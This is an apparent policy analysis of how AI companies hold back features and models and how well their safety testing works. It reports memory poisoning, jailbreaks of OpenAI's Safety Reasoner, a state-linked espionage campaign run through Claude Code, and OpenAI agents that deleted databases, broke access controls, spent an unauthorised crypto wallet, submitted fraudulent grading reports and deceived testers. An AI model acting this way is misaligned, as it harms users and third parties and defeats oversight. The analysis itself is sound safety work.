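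In April the update went against the Model Spec but broke no launch rule, because OpenAI hadn't yet made this kind of behaviour a reason to hold a model back. The new rule is a published launch standard, so outsiders can judge later releases by it. It sets no maximum score for sycophancy, which leaves OpenAI to decide how much sycophancy should block a launch. But a numerical limit on the tests OpenAI was running in April wouldn't have stopped the update, since the model did well on them. The rule is useful mainly because a tester's concerns about a model can now stop its launch.

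### Testing with memory

Standard evaluations start a new conversation, ask a question and score the reply, so they can miss the effects of memory. Tested that way, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have looked like the least sycophantic of the five models in Jain and colleagues' study, but its sycophancy rate rose by 45 points when it had a memory profile. Standard tests of prompt injection have a similar gap, because an assistant can summarize a malicious document well and also save a false memory that has no visible effect until a later conversation.

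A memory-aware test asks the same question several times and changes only what the model knows about the user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' version, the model sees no profile, a matching profile, another person's profile or a long unrelated text. Comparing the replies separates the effect of memory from the difficulty of the question. The test should also include questions that memory helps to answer, as *PersistBench* does, because otherwise a model that ignored its memory would get the best score.

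The faults a test can find also depend on whether it uses the product's own memory system. *PersistBench* supplies ready-made memories, so it can't detect when a product leaves a correction out of the memories it writes. Bensal and colleagues ran the conversations through real memory systems and found that fault. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds questions about things the user never said, to see whether the chatbot claims to remember them.

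To test for planted memories, the tester puts malicious text in one session and then gives the agent ordinary work in new ones. Checking separately whether the agent wrote, retrieved and used the false memory shows which step needs a better defence. Even these tests cover far less history than a real account does. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chats, while some ChatGPT users have been building up memories since 2024.

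### User control and the benefits of memory

The companies address these risks mainly by giving users control. All three products let people turn memory off or hold a temporary chat that adds nothing to it. The Decoder describes a summary page in ChatGPT's 2026 version where users can correct an entry or tell the chatbot not to mention it again. These controls work best for people who know something is wrong, but Microsoft points out that users may never suspect a planted memory. In the design OpenAI described in 2024, deleting a chat didn't delete the memories from it, which many people wouldn't expect.

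Memory also makes chatbots more useful, sometimes in ways that improve safety. Bensal and colleagues found that when users' stored beliefs were correct, memory led models to fix 72–87% of their wrong answers on moral questions and 38–43% on science questions. A chatbot that remembers a user's severe peanut allergy can leave peanuts out of a recipe without a reminder.

A company can also look for danger across conversations. A message about losing a job and another, a week later, about giving away a beloved dog may each seem harmless, but together they could be a reason to ask how the person is. OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent also relied partly on noticing patterns over time. A separate safety system could look for warning signs in past chats without showing those chats to the model that gives advice on a family quarrel, so the chatbot wouldn't have to personalise every answer.

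## What has led companies to delay, restrict or withdraw a feature?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update after releasing it to users, but companies have also held features back before launch, over concerns such as fraud and investors' doubts. In the best-known cases, no capability threshold has stopped a feature outright. Dangerous capabilities have mostly led companies to hold back whole models, while they have held back features more because of foreseeable misuse, public outcry, legal risk and money.

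### Voice Engine

Voice Engine, an OpenAI model, can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and began using it for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023. ChatGPT spoke in a few preset voices, and OpenAI held back a riskier feature that would have let customers copy a voice of their choice. OpenAI later explained that it had limited the model to spoken replies because the technology carried new risks.

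In late 2023, OpenAI began testing voice copying privately with a small group of partners. On 29 March 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, it announced that it would preview the feature but not release it widely. Its stated reason was the potential for misuse, especially in an election year. The announcement contains no measurements of that risk, but the danger is fairly obvious, since anyone with a short clip of a bank customer speaking might get past a voice check. OpenAI urged banks to phase out such checks.

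The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they weren't allowed to let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also added a watermark, a hidden signal that lets it trace the audio.

OpenAI believed any wide release should have two protections: a check that the original speaker had knowingly added their voice to the service, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would not imitate. These conditions are more concrete than Anthropic's aim of getting prompt-injection rates "much closer to zero", because an outsider could at least see whether both protections existed at launch. But OpenAI didn't specify how well they had to work or set a date for deciding on a release.

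Doctors in one of the partner programmes used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. Because OpenAI held the feature back, patients elsewhere couldn't get the same help from the company. The benefit of waiting was also limited, since OpenAI itself expected the technology to spread whether or not the company released it.

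### Developer access to deep research

In the second case, OpenAI at first appears to have delayed a feature over concerns about persuasion. In February 2025, it offered deep research in ChatGPT but not through its API, which lets outside programmers build a model into their own software. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* quotes an early version of the system card, in which OpenAI linked this decision to its work on persuasion: "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API".

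TechCrunch reported that OpenAI soon called the wording incorrect and said its persuasion research was separate from its decision about the API. The corrected *Deep Research System Card* (2025) still describes that research but no longer mentions withholding the API.

The test results wouldn't have required a delay either. OpenAI compared deep research's arguments with human ones from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Human judges would prefer the model's argument to a randomly chosen human one about 80–90% of the time. In a simulated con, deep research persuaded GPT-4o to make a payment in 36% of conversations. It tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 24% of the time, compared with 62% for the smaller o3-mini.

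OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated the deep research model Medium for persuasion, the highest level at which the company's framework then allowed release. OpenAI also thought deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass persuasion campaign, but it acknowledged that its tests missed much of what makes real campaigns work, such as personalised messages and repeated exposure. A developer with API access could have automated both, so there was a reasonable case for delaying API access even with a Medium rating.

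anna (2025), in *OpenAI Launches Deep Research API and Adds Web Search*, dates the developer release to 27 June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that it included versions based on o3 and o4-mini. By then, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

The order of events fits either a delay over persuasion or an ordinary product schedule. Given OpenAI's correction, the case is weak evidence that a persuasion risk ever stopped a feature. There is better evidence for a smaller delay, in which OpenAI first gave deep research to Pro subscribers, then did more human and automated testing before offering it to others.

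### Sexual content in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The feature would have been limited to text. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI first planned to launch it in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to work on what it considered higher priorities for more users. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely.

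OpenAI's own advisers had opposed adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the dispute. All eight members of the company's council on well-being and AI, made up of researchers and other experts, warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach".

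Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led the team that wrote the rules for OpenAI's products, also opposed the plan. Futurism reports that OpenAI later fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. It is unclear from public accounts why she lost her job.

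The age check was another problem. OpenAI estimates whether someone is an adult from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that could have given up to 12 million of them access to erotica, though many would never have looked for it. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no age check was foolproof. A stricter check would lock out more adults, who would then have to prove their age another way.

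Engineers also struggled to make the models produce only legal erotica. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote scenes involving incest and bestiality, which the engineers found hard to filter out.

OpenAI said it put the feature on indefinite hold because it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This closely matches the council's first concern. But OpenAI had kept working on the feature despite the council's unanimous warning, so the warning alone evidently wasn't enough to stop it.

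Business and legal pressure probably contributed to the decision. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider effort to drop side projects, and OpenAI announced the same week that it was closing its video app, Sora. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children. People familiar with the earlier delay gave the Journal similar reasons, which NDTV lists as competing priorities, internal caution and unsolved technical problems.

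The reasons for delaying, restricting or withdrawing a feature are hard to separate because one fault can give a company several of them. An age check that lets in one minor in eight puts children at risk, exposes the company to lawsuits and makes the product less attractive to investors. OpenAI made the final decision about ChatGPT's adult content option itself, and its Preparedness Framework didn't require that decision. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the option still had no launch date.

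### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give it a photo of a real person and ask it to remove their clothes or put them in a sexual pose. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Some showed children, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

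On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. According to DW, the company wanted to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. Paying users are easier to trace, but under this first restriction, anyone willing to pay could still use the tool.

Within a week, X announced two stronger measures. It said it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only where this was illegal, so access to the feature depended on local law.

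By then, according to LexisNexis, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or started their own inquiries. xAI restricted the feature after large numbers of people had already been harmed. It's difficult to say whether public outcry or legal exposure persuaded the company, because the two came almost together.

The restrictions also worked poorly at first. TechSpot (2026) cited reports that users could easily get around the new block. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on the Grok platform. This suggests that xAI hadn't removed images Grok had already made, though it doesn't by itself prove that Grok could still make new ones.

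Others have since tried to take the decision away from the company. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the Labour MP Jess Asato was seeking a court order to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) shows that the British regulator's investigation was still ongoing in October.

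An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Unlike a capability threshold, the ban applies to a particular use, however weak the model. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule, since the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks and should have helped prevent the abuse. On that view, the main failure was in enforcing the existing law.

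Grok's image editing and OpenAI's Voice Engine can both copy a real person's likeness from a small sample, and the misuse of both was easy to foresee. OpenAI let a few partners use Voice Engine, but only with the speaker's consent. X let users edit a picture of someone with a short prompt, without requiring that person's consent.

### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, rather than a single feature. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

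On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with new safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company had kept this level of ability from the public for about two months.

On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and limited access to selected users. The "safety concerns" in the headline of the AFP report, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), could refer to either dangerous abilities or bad behaviour.

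OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two days earlier because its behaviour in alignment tests included deception and going beyond its task. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Several experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

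Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also pointed out that a company can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault without removing the cause. The same problem applies to a model that replaces a shelved one, so its good score is convincing only if the improvement also appears in situations the company didn't train for.

In August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that the original Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity, the company paused only the internal activities with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Less than eight weeks later, it launched dots on Astra.

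### Do companies stop models but not features?

The table sorts the clearer cases by ground. Some appear more than once because companies often had several reasons.

| Ground | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, with or without a formal threshold | Voice copying with Voice Engine | Mythos Preview; some internal work with Astra |
| Bad behaviour or weak resistance to attack | Claude for Chrome, kept to 1,000 users at first; memory, switched off in ChatGPT agent at launch | GPT-6.1 Astra; the GPT-4o update, after release |
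| Legal exposure | Grok's image editing; probably sexual content in ChatGPT | None of these cases |
| Public outcry | Grok's image editing | None as the main ground |
| Commercial reasons | Sexual content in ChatGPT; the Sora app | None of these cases |

Companies have held back individual features as well as whole models. Voice Engine is one example, and OpenAI has kept erotica out of ChatGPT for more than a year since announcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI also limited their browser features because of a measured weakness, before any public scandal forced them to.

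In these cases, formal capability thresholds have held back work on models but haven't stopped a feature. The closest case was ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched with added safeguards, as its framework allows.

The thresholds cover catastrophic harm, and neither a stolen voice nor an erotic chat causes harm on that scale, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that companies are careless about features. A company can also reduce the risk of many features without cancelling them, by removing one tool, limiting the number of users or requiring approval before a purchase. If a model tends to deceive people, the company can't simply switch that tendency off, so it has more reason to hold back the whole release.

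The launch of dots a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how separate decisions about models and features can be. The two decisions were consistent, because dots ran on an earlier model that OpenAI had already tested and released. But a company can hold back a new model while giving an old one far more access and time to act, so a model hold is weak evidence of how cautious the company is with features.

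### Holds the public never hears about

The public record also leaves out features that companies drop before announcing them. OpenAI had the technology behind Voice Engine in late 2022 but didn't publicly preview voice copying until March 2024, so until then outsiders had no announced launch to watch for. Sexual content in ChatGPT is unusual because Altman announced it early, which made every later delay visible.

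Internal decisions are even harder to observe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal use of a long-running model because of unwanted behaviour, and had restored limited access several weeks before publication.

Unreported cancellations could easily distort a comparison of how often companies stop features and models. Suppose a company works on 40 features in a year. It quietly drops eight as unsafe, cancels one it had already announced, and launches the other 31. Outsiders know about 32 features and see one stopped, or about 3%. The true figure is nine out of 40, or 22.5%. If the company also works on five widely expected models and shelves one, outsiders see 20% stopped. They would conclude that the company is much stricter with models, although it stopped a slightly larger share of its features.

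The hidden cases might equally have nothing to do with safety. Companies also drop features because they are expensive, don't work or interest nobody, so a count of abandoned projects would mix these with dangerous ones. To test the claim properly, an outsider would need the reasons that companies recorded when they made each decision.

Reasons companies give afterwards are less reliable. A company may prefer to describe a commercial retreat as caution, and The Next Web accuses OpenAI of doing roughly this when it presented its hold on erotica as a matter of research. With deep research, by contrast, OpenAI denied a safety reason that it had published itself.

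## Were the rules followed, and what did the tests miss?

Companies have mostly followed the letter of their own rules when releasing features, partly because the rules require so little. The most serious allegation that a company broke its rules at launch concerns a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The gaps in testing are clearer. Some testers have had only days to test, or have tested an earlier version than the one customers got. Several of the worst agent incidents of 2026 also happened inside the companies, during training or testing.

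### Three late or missing safety reports

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they promised to be more open about how they manage severe risks. Neither promise set a deadline, so it's hard to call a late report a breach.

Deep research is the only feature among the best-known cases. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February, so Pro subscribers used the agent for about three weeks before outsiders could read the test results. OpenAI says in the card that it finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch. If so, the delay didn't make the decision less careful, but it still went against the spirit of the 2023 promise because users and researchers couldn't check the company's reasoning while the product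 was new.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card with general availability. Yet within days people could use the experimental version in Google's free app. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Labelling a model experimental doesn't make it less risky, so this release also went against the spirit of the promises, though not clearly against their wording.

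OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. That is reasonable, since GPT-4.1 was weaker than other models OpenAI had built, and by this definition the company broke no rule. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, and developers could give GPT-4.1 any tools they liked.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

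In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of launching it without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to protect against a misaligned model, such as one that sabotages safety research. The case could become the first test of California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

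OpenAI's defence depends on how it interprets the framework. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had recently noticed the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needs these safeguards, even if only staff use it. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its experts and the Safety Advisory Group had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability.

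Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the framework was ambiguous and thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the launch. If a company can wait until the day it releases a product to explain what its rule meant, it can avoid almost any breach.

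The judgement about autonomy is also open to question. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, had seen GPT-5.3-Codex find new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. This makes a confident finding of no long-range autonomy harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that the model could carry out a long plan alone, because CAISI's own security experts took part in the testing.

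The model could work for so long partly because of compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model doesn't run out of room for new input. The disputed ability therefore depends partly on the software around the model, although the complaint is about the model.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI has little else to rely on. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked about the case. OpenAI has since adopted its separate governance framework, which might make a similar complaint harder to bring.

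A related dispute followed in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026), Calvin argued that the model appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical for cybersecurity, which would have required stronger safeguards before development could continue, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI later called Astra its first model to reach Critical, so it apparently hadn't classified the earlier model that way. It did admit that it had underestimated the earlier model.

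| Case | Feature or model | Company's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, card three weeks late | Feature | It had finished testing before launch | Breach of the spirit |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, card three weeks late | Model | The release was experimental | Breach of the spirit |
| GPT-4.1, no card | Model | It wasn't a frontier model | No breach, on OpenAI's definition |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, missing safeguards | Model | The rule applies only with long-range autonomy | Plausible breach of a written rule, disputed |
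| Hugging Face break-in, safeguards for Critical | Unreleased model | The company underestimated the model | Plausible breach of a written rule, disputed |

### Less time to test

A company can follow its rules and still test badly. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for safety tests that had once taken months. One GPT-4 tester said that testing had lasted six months and that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two. Some o3 testers had less than a week. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time with simple harnesses, and that it expected more effort would have produced higher scores.

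OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves a lot of time. People would have needed far longer to write the 16,600 attack emails that OpenAI later used to test dots. But an automated test mostly finds the kinds of failure its designers had in mind, while a person who notices something odd can spend a week investigating it.

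The number of hours doesn't measure thoroughness well either, because it reveals little about the testers' skill. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours on the main safeguard against cyber misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, in two campaigns between December 2025 and January 2026. That total is far more than the 10 to 40 hours that each GPT-4 tester interviewed in 2023 had spent. Yet OpenAI noticed that skilled groups found ways around the safeguard quickly, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none that worked on every request.

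### Testing one version and shipping another

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. The company had faced the same criticism in December 2024 over its o1 model, because some of the published results came from a different version from the one it released.

OpenAI documents the problem unusually clearly for GPT-5.3-Codex. The red-teamers attacked the Safety Reasoner, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. They tested it with two older models, GPT-5.2-Thinking and then GPT-5.2-Codex, but never with GPT-5.3-Codex. During the campaigns, OpenAI also changed the Safety Reasoner's settings a few times and revised the policies that define dangerous content. The company thought testing with the newer model could change some results,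 but probably not by much.

That may be right, because the Safety Reasoner judges text and the older models write similar text. But a more capable model could produce an attack that the older ones couldn't, in a form the Safety Reasoner had never seen. Only testing the more capable model together with the Safety Reasoner would settle this.

Even with the older models, the red-teamers found many weaknesses. In one campaign, they submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak. Six worked on all six test requests, and 14 more worked on at least four of them. In the other campaign, experts confirmed 132 cases in which the Safety Reasoner failed to block something it should have blocked. OpenAI concluded that the jailbreaks weren't serious enough to delay the launch and promised to fix them afterwards.

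This was looser than OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent seven months earlier, when it patched the seven universal jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute had found. This time, OpenAI reasoned that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them. It also required anyone who frequently used the riskier hacking functions to prove their identity.

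Testing the right version of a feature means testing the whole product, including the harness, the tools and the confirmation policy. If a system card identified only the model, readers couldn't tell from it whether any of these had changed since the tests.

### What outside evaluators could do

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI ran automated tests and used the model to look for unknown bugs in real software. The AI Security Institute also received a version with the Safety Reasoner switched on. In about ten hours, its testers developed a universal jailbreak that needed only one message. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak got past the safeguards on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests supplied by OpenAI.

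In ten hours of work, the institute found a serious weakness for OpenAI to fix, which suggests that even brief outside access is worth having. But access doesn't give an evaluator a veto, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The company also chose whom to invite, what to give them and what to do with the results.

OpenAI also reports that, on a deliberately difficult test set, the Safety Reasoner caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Making it strict enough to stop most of the jailbreaks would probably have blocked many more answers for security professionals doing legitimate work.

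### Grades for the frameworks

Whether companies follow their frameworks matters less if the frameworks demand little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. The graders worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

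Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The graders also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all the practices behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
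| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, where AI companies could learn from other industries' long experience. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. This matters especially for features, because a company that checks only for weapons and hacking is unlikely to notice before launch that a memory feature makes its model more sycophantic.

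Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments depend on phrases such as "as appropriate", so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept them. They also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, which was the central question in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex two months later.

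These grades call for some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so a company that disagrees with SaferAI's idea of good risk management will score badly. The grades measure companies' written promises, and a company might do more or less than it promises. Some of the policies have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, so its first place in 2025 may not reflect its current rules.

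### What it takes to justify a launch

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers can no longer safely assume that the people who wrote a good safety case understood the system, because companies work under greater time pressure and AI can now write a coherent document that nobody has properly understood.

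The proposed remedy is to test the decision-maker's understanding directly. The person would have to explain the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company had framed the decision that way. They would also have to show that they could reason about each of these, predict what would happen, challenge it and revise it. Finally, they would list what they didn't understand and whether it mattered. For an always-on agent, an executive might have to predict what it would do if a user withdrew permission halfway through a job, and identify the weakest part of the evidence.

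Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two cases on paper. One was a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent, and the other was a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that the exercise improved the safety argument and the design of the system. But they didn't try the tests on real decision-makers, so there is no evidence yet that the method would stop a bad launch.

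Ziosi and colleagues sort such problems into three groups: those that exist because scientists don't agree on a method, those that exist because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those that exist because companies don't do what everyone agrees they should. A late system card belongs in the third group, and a deadline would solve it. The lack of a reliable test for long-range autonomy belongs in the first, and a deadline could make it worse by encouraging companies to use whatever test they have.

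### Spying with Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the clearest known case of serious misuse of a released agent. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few important points.

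The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work and connected it to additional tools. The harness was essential to the attack because a plain chatbot couldn't have searched the victims' networks. Even with the harness, Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented login details, which slowed the attackers down.

Anthropic had tested its models' hacking skills before release, but its safety framework had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.3-Codex card that hacking puzzles, one of the usual tests, measure isolated technical skills but not the ability to plan and run a realistic campaign. The puzzles also don't test whether a skilled group can persuade the model to help.

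Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection of similar misuse. This supports the companies' claim that they learn from releasing features. But the misuse had already harmed the victims, most of whom had never chosen to use Claude.

### Deleted files and databases

Ordinary accidents have also followed releases. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted important files and whole databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automatically written entry in a public incident monitor, adds that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand.

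OpenAI had known about this kind of failure since at least February. While developing GPT-5.3-Codex, it found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions after a user had edited the same files. It trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. It also wrote a test of whether the model preserved a user's changes, which is narrower than testing whether it recognises that a command would wipe a company's database.

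The product's default settings also limit the damage. At the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's Codex could edit only the current project's files and had no network access unless the user granted wider access. Users who do so because the agent keeps stopping to ask lose some of that protection and depend mainly on the model's judgement. The developers' reports don't establish how often GPT-5.6 deleted anything, so it's impossible to tell whether the test missed a common fault or a rare one.

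### OpenAI's published incidents

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to publish reports on its own misbehaving agents. It had already confirmed that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure rules in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported a total of 19 by mid-October. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

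OpenAI labelled two of the four October cases critical. In one, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. In the other, a model looking for public data gained access to internal systems and changed them.

In a third case, during testing on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 family found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this only in September. Developers had been using GPT-5.6 since at least early July, so customers were using a related model while OpenAI's records already contained evidence of a relevant fault.

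All three cases happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, not in features already on sale, so a review of a feature launch wouldn't have prevented them. But the same kind of behaviour could affect customers if the company releases the models with similar tools.

The automated scoring also had weaknesses. In the hospital data case, a second model graded the agent's work and didn't consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, suspects that such scoring rewarded successful cheating in the training behind the Hugging Face incident, making similar behaviour more likely. In another incident, on 6 October, a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

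OpenAI has since strengthened its security, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation. It has also blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. The block should protect outsiders from experiments that go wrong, but it also makes the tests less like real use, since browser agents work on the live internet. OpenAI will need realistic copies of websites to find the same faults safely.

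### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australia's government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal in June. Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators didn't believe at that stage that it had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

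OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach caused more anger than the data involved. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials criticised the company for taking months. Emails and texts later cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays and worries in Canberra too.

The early coverage doesn't make clear whether the agent was part of a released product. If it was an internal model, the failure was in how OpenAI contained its experiments. If customers could already use the same agent, a pre-launch test should have checked whether it respected access controls. OpenAI's later changes to training and evaluation would address only the first possibility.

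Reporting deadlines might not have helped much in either case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that deadlines under the EU's code of practice run from when the company becomes aware of an incident. A company that takes three months to notice a break-in can still report it on time. The reports also go to regulators, not the public. The same article notes that an incident like the wiki posts, with no security breach and no measurable harm, doesn't fit the code's categories well.

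### The European Commission's inquiries

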